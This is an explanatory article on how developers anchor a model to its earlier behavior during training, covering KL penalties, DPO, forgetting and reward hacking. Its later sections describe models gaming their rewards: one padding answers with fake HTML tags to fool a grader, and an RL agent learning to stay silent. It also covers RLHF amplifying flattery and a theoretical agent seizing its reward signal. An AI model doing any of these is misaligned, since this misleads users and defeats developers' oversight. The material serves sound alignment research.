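# Using a model's own earlier behavior as the reference for what to preserve

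## What does it mean to use a model's earlier behavior as a reference?

Developers often change an AI model after training it. They fine-tune it for a new task, reward it for better answers, or try to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Any deliberate change to a trained model is an *intervention*, and developers want each one to change some things about the model and preserve the rest. It is usually easy to specify what should change, but harder to specify what should stay the same. A developer who teaches a chat assistant to write better database queries also wants it to keep speaking Portuguese, refusing to write malware, and admitting when it doesn't know something, and to keep thousands of other habits that nobody has listed.

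Without a list of what to preserve, developers usually use the model's earlier behavior instead. They keep a copy of the model from before the intervention, called the *reference model*, and discourage differences between it and the model being trained. An *anchor* is any loss (a quantity that training drives down), dataset or constraint that pulls the changing model back toward a reference. A good anchor secures fidelity, meaning resemblance to the earlier model. Fidelity is separate from quality, which is whether the earlier model behaved well enough to be worth resembling. Much of the trouble with anchors comes from confusing the two.

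### Responses as probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Researchers call a model viewed this way a *policy*.

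Training alters the policy by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses that someone supplies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because RL works on responses the model already produces, it mostly changes how likely existing options are. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared next-token probabilities before and after RL and found that training rarely promoted tokens that had been highly unlikely in the original model. Both methods can also change behavior they weren't aimed at, because every behavior depends on the same weights. For example, an update meant for database queries can also shift the answers to questions about Portuguese verbs.

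A frozen copy is a saved set of weights that training does not change. In RL it is typically a snapshot from after SFT and before any RL, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). During training, the developer runs the copy over each response the changing model has produced and records the probability the copy gives to every token. The copy generates no text and needs no learning step, but processing every response in full still takes a lot of compute at scale.

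### KL divergence

The standard measure of the gap between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over responses y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

which is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response is under P than under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

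Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and an answer. The reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1. After fine-tuning, each has probability 0.5. With the new model first,

KL(new‖reference) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

With the reference first,

KL(reference‖new) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

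The two numbers differ because each averages over a different model's responses. The version with the new model first, the *reverse* KL, is large when the new model often gives responses that the reference almost never gave. It is the most common penalty in RL, as Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback. The version with the reference first, the *forward* KL, is large when the new model has dropped responses that the reference used to give.

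The two KL directions can differ widely when a behavior is wholly new. Suppose the only effect of training is that, in 1% of responses, the model now does something to which the reference gave a probability of one in a billion. The forward KL is about 0.01 and the reverse KL about 0.15. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows more generally that the amount of probability that moves to the new behavior limits the forward KL, however unlikely the behavior was under the reference, while the reverse KL keeps growing as that likelihood falls.

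The direction of the KL divergence also affects what a model can learn. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested both directions in a method that trains a model to match a teacher's probabilities. On facts from recent news that were new to the model, accuracy was 38% with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. On tool use, where the model already had some skill, the gap was smaller, at 66% and 56%. This is probably because reverse KL weights each response by the probability the model being trained gives it, and that probability is close to zero for a fact the model has not learned.

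### Three choices in every anchor

Anyone building an anchor has to decide which model to use as the reference, which prompts to compare the models on, and which of their properties to compare.

The reference is usually the model just before the intervention, but it can also be updated during training. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a frozen reference with one that took on the current weights at every update, and the frozen one gave better results overall. *ARMOR* (2026), an RL method, reached a higher peak in performance when the reference was replaced every 80, 120 or 160 training steps than when it was never replaced. The two results are compatible because ARMOR's reference stays fixed between replacements. With periodic replacement, however, a model can stay close to each successive reference and still end up far from where it began. The choice of snapshot also mattered.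 ARMOR improved a model even when it started from a checkpoint whose performance had already declined, but starting from the peak checkpoint led to markedly higher performance.

KL is defined for each prompt, so a single figure for the KL between two models is an average over prompts that somebody chose, and that choice deserves more attention than it gets. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured the reverse KL between an RL-trained reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model. It was 8.47 on questions about current events, 19.28 on ethical judgments and 345.65 on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. These figures cover whole responses, so longer responses can inflate them, but the figure for current events would still have been a poor guide to the figure for the toxicity prompts.

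In RL the penalty normally runs on the prompts of the new task, because those are the prompts at hand. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that these are the wrong prompts for preventing forgetting. They prove that the change in a model's average score on an old task is at most

B × √(H × D / 2),

where B is the range of possible scores, H the maximum response length in tokens, and D the average forward KL per token *on the old task's prompts*. The bound is loose. With scores between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, a per-token KL of 0.001 still permits a drop of 0.71. Its use is in showing where the comparison has to take place. When Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, a KL penalty on the current task's prompts made the models learn each new task less well at all three model sizes.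 It did not reliably improve what they retained, although on the 4-billion-parameter model final accuracy did rise, from 48.5% to 52.2%.

However, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL measured only on the new task predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. A curve fitted to KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits, and 71% in language models. Later papers report weaker relationships. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was sometimes negative, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. New-task KL seems to be a fair rough gauge of forgetting, but a low value doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten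 little. Even if KL predicts forgetting across training runs, adding a penalty on it may not prevent forgetting.

*Continual Learning for Generative AI*, a survey by Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), describes penalties on the distance between old and new weights, internal activations or outputs. A weight penalty needs no prompts, but equal changes to two weights can have very unequal effects on behavior. For small updates, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is approximately a weighted sum of squares and products of the weight changes, in which the weights that most affect the output count most. Comparing sampled responses requires only their text, but comparing probabilities detects shifts too small to show in a handful of samples.

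Some of those shifts are trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for the points in a response where two models disagreed most, using KL divergence scaled by each model's uncertainty. The differences it found include double dollar signs instead of single ones around formulas, and headings instead of bold text.

### What a small average leaves out

A low average KL on a set of ordinary prompts implies nothing about prompts outside the set, because the average doesn't include them. Rare prompts inside the set barely affect the average, since one prompt in 100,000 with a KL of 10 adds only 0.0001 to it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a case where one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but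 ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum also show that a model's worst-case behavior can change a lot, in this case for the better, while its behavior on ordinary prompts barely changes. They trained a model instructed to keep a password secret, and compared their method with training that lowers the risk of a leak directly. Both methods cut the worst-case risk by about the same amount, but theirs changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts over a hundred times less, as measured by KL divergence at the first token of the response.

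It can as easily be for the worse. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless chat mixed with insecure code. Training on insecure code alone can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow bad examples lead to broad misbehavior. The models trained on mixtures gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the code examples, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. A comparison limited to the standard questions would have missed nearly all of the damage. Dubiński and colleagues counted bad answers and did not measure KL, but the same lesson applies to KL comparisons.

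### The main kinds of anchor

The simplest anchor in RL is the *KL penalty*, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy being trained and a reference policy. The best possible policy under this penalty is the reference policy reweighted by reward. *Self-distillation* trains a model to match its own outputs or probabilities, those of an earlier copy, or those it produces under a different prompt. *Replay* mixes old data, or generated substitutes, into the new training. OpenAI used a form of replay for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Lambert recounts that its developers added ordinary pretraining text to the RL stage to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

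Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. It uses a *forget set*, data whose influence should be removed, and a *retain set*, data on which the model should behave as it did before. *Consistency training* uses a model's own outputs as targets to teach it to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated samples. The reference in that case may be the current model under another prompt rather than an earlier version.

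### Why the earlier model, and what the comparison cannot show

An earlier model is a popular reference in large part because it is convenient. It already exists when the intervention begins, and comparing against it requires prompts but no correct answers, which saves the cost of labeling. It also covers behavior that nobody wrote down, such as tone, hedging, or the handling of a half-finished question. For some purposes, it is also a good standard. Lambert describes RL runs that degenerated into repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters, and nearly any fluent earlier model is a better reference than the models those runs produced.

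This comparison counts every change from the earlier behavior as damage. In the earlier example with two responses, the probability of refusal fell from 0.9 to 0.5. If the prompt asked for help with a poisoning, the model has become more dangerous. If it asked how to kill a frozen computer process, the model has improved, because it is less likely to refuse a harmless request. The reverse KL is 0.51 in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities of the responses, not on which response is better.

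Telling whether a change from the earlier model is an improvement or a regression requires knowing the right answer. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes a *positive flip*, where the old model was wrong and the new one is right, from a *negative flip*, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) applies the idea to language models, where a new version can get questions wrong that the old one got right, even when its average score improves. Both kinds of flip move the model away from its reference, so a method that prevented every negative flip only by keeping the new model close to the old one would prevent the positive flips too.

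The word "forgetting" has the same ambiguity. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out that some researchers use it to mean drift in the weights or the policy, while others use it to mean lost performance on earlier tasks. New training sometimes improves performance on earlier tasks, which counts as forgetting under the first definition but as the opposite under the second.

In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that models about equally close to the original can differ widely in quality. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on translation in several ways that differed mainly in which weights could change, and measured forward KL from the original model. Training only the bottom 16 layers gave a KL of 0.10 and lowered the score for translation out of four pivot languages by 10 points. Training the bottom 4 layers and then the top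 8 gave a KL of 0.12 and raised the same score by 3.3 points. A third method, which made low-rank changes to the weights, gave a KL of 0.11 and lost 7.7 points on a set of general reasoning and coding tests, while the 4-and-8-layer version's score on those tests did not fall. Because KL was similar for all three models, telling the one that had improved from the two that had got worse required tests with their own standard of a good answer.

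## How does a KL penalty tie a model to its starting point?

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a standard for good answers through the reward. A KL penalty makes the model balance that reward against staying close to the reference. The best balance has an exact formula, which shows which of the reference's behaviors training can change and which it leaves alone.

### The objective and its optimum

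For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy in training gives response y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference gives it, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over responses sampled from π. The number β, which the developer chooses, is the price of departing from the reference. The KL here is the reverse KL, with the new model first.

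Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation of the best policy. The KL divergence is also an average over π's responses, so the objective is a single average:

E[r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Now define a new distribution,

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β × ln(π∗(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z. Put that into the objective, and the reference terms cancel:

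β × ln Z − β × KL(π‖π∗).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the optimum. π∗ is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

For any two responses a and b, Z cancels and the formula becomes

ln(π∗(a)/π∗(b)) = ln(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

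The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The reference model gives an honest answer with probability 0.2 and a flattering one with probability 0.8, so the odds of honesty are 0.25. The reward is 1 for honesty and 0 for flattery. At β = 1, the optimal model multiplies the reference odds by e, or 2.72, which gives odds of 0.68 and a probability of about 0.40. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, or 54.6, and the probability rises to about 0.93.

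So at β = 1, a perfectly trained model still flatters most of the time. A policy that was always honest would earn a reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The unchanged model scores 0.2, and the optimal policy scores 0.30.

The starting point matters as well as β. If the reference had been honest only 2% of the time, the same reward at β = 0.25 would have brought honesty to 53% instead of 93%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this dependence as a bias in RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually fit rewards to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward advantage of 1 means that people prefer the honest answer 73% of the time. The paper's ideal is a trained model that gives each answer as often as people prefer it. At β = 1, that happens only if the reference started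 at 50%. A model that starts at 20% ends at 40%, and replacing KL with other divergences from the same broad family does not remove the bias. The ideal is open to doubt, since a 73% preference for honesty does not justify flattering people the other 27% of the time, but the result depends on the starting point whether or not one accepts it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same optimum to work out when training makes flattery more common. For a behavior that a response either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is

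p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the reference's rate of the behavior, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) among the reference's responses with and without it. In the example, at β = 1, honesty changes by 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.34, or 0.20, which takes it from 0.20 to 0.40. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the reference nearly always answers the same way, so a model that is confident whatever the user's opinion has little flattery for training to amplify.

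Because the averages are of exponentials, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate them. Suppose that honest answers still earn 1 and most of the flattering ones earn 0, but 1% of the flattering ones are charming enough to earn 3. At β = 1, the probability of an honest answer rises from 0.20 to 0.36. At β = 0.25, it falls below 0.01. Lowering β has reversed the direction of the change, even though honest answers still earn far more on average than flattering ones.

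Shapira and colleagues found that real reward models favored agreement with the user's false belief on a nontrivial fraction of benchmark prompts. As a remedy, they derive the policy closest to the ordinary optimum among those that flatter no more than the reference did. This prevents training from amplifying flattery, but the earlier model is still the standard, so if it flatters 80% of the time, the new policy may flatter up to 80% of the time too.

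### What the reward leaves alone

When two responses earn the same reward, the second term in the log-odds formula is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference for any β. The optimal model therefore keeps any flaw in the reference that does not affect the reward.

A flaw in the reference can even become more common in the trained model. Suppose the reward checks only whether a math answer is correct, and the reference gives a correct and polite answer 10% of the time, a correct but condescending one 30% of the time, and a polite but wrong one 60% of the time. As β gets smaller, the wrong answers disappear, but the penalty keeps the polite and condescending correct answers at their original ratio of one to three, so condescension rises from 30% toward 75%.

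The same property partly explains why models lose variety after RL. If the reference uses one correct method for solving a problem 99 times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself reduces diversity, whatever algorithm optimizes it. They rescale the rewards so that every high-reward region gets a substantial share of the probability, which improved both diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

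A response to which the reference gives zero probability also has zero probability at the optimum, because zero times any reward factor is zero. Language models rarely give exactly zero to anything, so in practice such responses are extremely rare rather than impossible. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference and gets a reward of 1, while every other response gets 0. The optimum gives it a probability of about five in 100 million at β = 0.25 and about two in 100,000 at β = 0.1. It becomes common only near β = 0.05, at about one response in three. Even then, ordinary RL would probably not find it, because a run of two million samples would have about a 0.2% chance of producing it even once. This fits what *Sparse but Critical* found for unlikely tokens.

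Under a KL penalty, removing a response is easier than adding one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes a target distribution for a dialogue system that must never swear. The target gives every response with a curse word a probability of zero and rescales the others, keeping their relative probabilities the same. This amounts to a reward of minus infinity for swearing. No finite reward can introduce a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

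All of this describes the optimum for each prompt taken separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and training may stop well short of the optimum, so ratios that should stay fixed can drift.

### From KL control to a penalty on each token

The idea predates large language models. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, traces it to 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues, under the name "KL control". *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward model trained on human choices. They gave three reasons for the penalty. The first two were that it kept responses varied and kept the policy in the range where the reward model was accurate. The third was specific to their tasks. They asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, such as how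 positive it was, so they relied on the penalty to keep the text close enough to the reference model's to stay coherent and on topic, which the reward did not cover.

InstructGPT made the approach standard for chat assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, used the model produced by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the fixed reference. It applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

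Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from sampled responses. Each token contributes its log-probability under the new model minus its log-probability under the reference. If the new model gives the tokens of the three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, only the middle token adds to the estimate, by ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the training program subtracts 0.069 from the reward. When an answer is more likely under the reference than under the new model, the estimate is negative and the reward goes up, but the average over many samples is reliably zero or more.

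Whether the penalty works can depend on how a developer estimates the KL divergence and where they apply the estimate. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the log-ratio with a less noisy estimator, ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the new model's. Both average to the true KL divergence. A developer can subtract either one from the reward, as InstructGPT did with the log-ratio, or add it directly to the loss, as in GRPO, a popular RL algorithm for reasoning models. Of the four combinations, only subtracting the log-ratio from the reward moves the weights, on average, in the direction the objective calls for. Adding the log-ratio to the loss has an average effect of zero when the model trains on its own fresh samples, so the run behaves much as if it had no penalty.

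When Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, putting the log-ratio in the loss made training unstable, and putting the other estimator in the reward made it collapse. GRPO's combination was stable, although it does not optimize the intended objective. The correct version gave better results on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training task. Researchers can therefore report a β and a KL curve for a run that is not moving toward the optimum described above.

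The strength of the penalty can also vary during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they set a target KL instead. A controller raised β when the KL was too high and lowered it when it was too low, by at most 2% per step. When they trained a model to write positive-sounding continuations, the target was a KL of 10 over 24 tokens. At that KL, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the new model as under the old one, so the new model is only fairly loosely tied to the old one. After training with 5,000 human comparisons, the tuned model wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the original's 88% of the time.

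Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version sets β to zero. These recipes instead limit the gap between the model being trained and the slightly older version that generated its samples, which steadies each update but doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

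### The reference inside DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or any RL. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Any policy is the optimum for some reward, and that reward is

r(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Given pairs in which people preferred a response w to a response l, training minimizes the average of

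−ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))]).

The reference provides two fixed numbers for each pair. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. This is true whether the reference flatters 80% or 1% of the time, because the loss depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference.

If people prefer the honest answer in 73% of comparisons, then at β = 1 the loss is lowest when the model is honest 40% of the time, as in the RL example. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the same preferences would push honesty above 99.9%. Each update also gets smaller as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises above its value in the reference model. Updates can therefore become small while the rejected answer is still more likely, which is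 one way DPO can leave a flaw in place.

If people preferred the honest answer every time, the loss would have no minimum, since it would keep falling as the model moved further from the reference. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that DPO overfits more easily than RL with an explicit penalty because DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not throughout training. Some later methods, such as SimPO, leave the reference out of the loss.

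The reference in DPO doesn't have to be a true earlier version of the model. When the model that generated the comparison data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so the reference partly reflects human choices.

### The reference as a Bayesian prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for π∗ has the same form, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In the flattery example at β = 0.25, the reward counts as evidence of about 55 to 1 in favor of the honest answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-regularized training is better understood as Bayesian inference. Maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π∗), so training is a form of variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a Bayesian posterior.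 *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

This reading explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. The reading also separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it, so developers can tell a badly chosen target from a training failure. They can also approximate the target without training, for instance by discarding unacceptable samples from the original model.

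Researchers disagree about whether the posterior is desirable. If a system makes decisions and one response is best, the randomness left over from the reference seems to have no value. A developer who wants varied responses could reward variety directly, which would make closeness to the old model a stopgap. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution lets users measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single likeliest output is often poor. The case for the prior is stronger if human feedback will remain unreliable on hard questions, because the policy that best satisfies a faulty reward may be much worse than the posterior. It is also stronger if the goal is a model that predicts text well rather than one that acts.

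A model may also be unable to represent the posterior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one. As β gets smaller, the target approaches the reference restricted to valid responses, with all their variety. If a model can't represent that distribution, the best policy it can represent may be less diverse. For example, one policy might be varied and valid 95% of the time at a KL of 1, while another is repetitive and valid 99% of the time at a KL of 10. Below a β of about 0.004, the objective favors the repetitive policy.

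Training runs may also stop long before the Bayesian description applies. In one artificial task, Ziegler and colleagues could compute the optimal reward, and they found that the model still fell significantly short of it after two million samples, though more training largely closed the gap. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) favors the Bayesian reading but notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the KL reaches a threshold. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account helps little in choosing settings such as β.

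The word "prior" can also mislead. A prior normally expresses how plausible something is before any evidence, but the reference's probabilities mostly reflect how often its training led it to say something. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers. If the reference does, the KL penalty discourages the trained model from asserting it less often, and the reward has to supply enough evidence to overcome that penalty.

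## Does staying near the starting point prevent reward hacking?

A reward is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a policy can score well on it without doing what the developer intended, which is called *reward hacking*. At best, a KL penalty keeps the policy among responses for which the reward is already accurate, but it does not correct the reward itself.

### The case for the penalty, and a direct test

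A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses, which typically come from the reference model. On similar responses, its scores should track human judgment reasonably well. On text unlike its training data, they can be badly wrong, and RL tends to push the model toward the errors that raise the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting this damage as the main purpose of the KL penalty. It cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the true quality of a model's responses began to fall once the model's KL divergence from the starting model grew too large.

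Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the penalty with a reward that is easy to fool. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward came either from a fixed rule that checked the final answer or from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that graded the solution from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

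| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training against the judge nearly destroyed the larger model's accuracy. The smaller model earned high grades by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The penalty prevented the collapse in the larger model but helped the smaller one only slightly. When training used the rule instead, which is harder to fool, the penalty made almost no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 points.

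Gradient regularization, in the last column, uses no reference. It penalizes steep gradients, which steers training toward weights where a small change barely affects the reward. The theory is that hacks tend to occur at narrow peaks in the reward. This method did best in all four cases. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either method for these math runs, so a better β might narrow the gap.

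### When the reference is only an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a KL limit can fail even when the reference model imitates people who would never misbehave. They distinguish a *trusted policy*, such as the humans who produced the training data, from a *base policy*, a model that predicts what those humans would do. "Trusted" means only that these humans would avoid the specific outcomes the developer fears. The developer wants the new policy to stay close to the trusted policy, but can measure its distance only from the base policy.

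A policy that stays close to the model can still be far from the people the model was trained to imitate. Suppose the people never take a certain action, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001 but otherwise matches them. Then KL(people ‖ model), the divergence that imitation training makes small, is only about 0.001. A new policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes does something the people never do.

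A better imitator would not remove this problem, because a careful one has to leave some probability on actions it cannot rule out. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what people will do by taking a weighted average of the predictions of many candidate programs. In a situation the data do not cover, programs that fit the past equally well may make very different predictions, and all of them keep some weight.

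The paper uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computable program and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L). For any program that predicts the people well, there is an altered version with an added instruction to switch to a near-optimal reward-seeking policy once some event E has happened. If E has never happened, the altered program fits the data exactly as well as the original. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Every program has such an altered version, so at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's prediction after E goes to the reward-seeking policy.

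An RL agent can then adopt that policy with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The imitator assigns each sequence of the policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability the policy does, so the KL is at most Δ × ln 2. This bound applies to the total over everything the agent does from then on. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total would be at most about 693 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.001 nats per action.

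Δ covers the code for the reward function, for recognizing E, for a target level of reward combined with the imitator's probability for the history so far, and for a search procedure. A reward that adds up an incoming signal takes very little code. The size of the training set does not appear in the bound. More data can make simple unprecedented events rarer, but only barely. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

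The theorem establishes only that a high-reward policy exists within a modest KL budget, not that training will find it or that it will be harmful. To conclude that it will be harmful, one must also assume that near-maximal reward requires something bad, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and that the agent is capable of doing it. Cohen and colleagues take these assumptions from earlier work.

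### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, as the base policy. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. Because they had trouble finding a fixed β that worked, they built the agent so that it could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

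The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, so a long run of mutual silence produced a high total reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty lines. After those, the base model also predicted more empty lines, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a 20-nat budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 88.7%.

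A budget of 10 nats roughly allows a policy to do consistently what the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the base model that imitates them, though nobody could measure that distance directly. They also lengthened the conversation while keeping the total budget fixed, which lowered the KL per token. The agent was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. In a long conversation, behavior can therefore change completely even when the KL per token is low.

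The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and the theorem relies on a link between a policy's simplicity and its being close to optimal, but the two were unrelated in the silent policy. The agent did find a simple pattern to which the base model gave too much probability, and it could keep following that pattern with very little KL divergence from the base model.

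### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator's average with a minimum. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of candidate programs that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one candidate answers a question with probability 0.7 and refuses with probability 0.3, while another answers with probability 0.4 and refuses with probability 0.6. The pessimistic imitator answers with probability 0.4 and refuses with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks a human what to do.

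If the true description of the people is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the people never take, so a policy with a finite KL from the imitator can't take that action. If the true description was among the original candidates, a low enough plausibility threshold keeps it in the set forever with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

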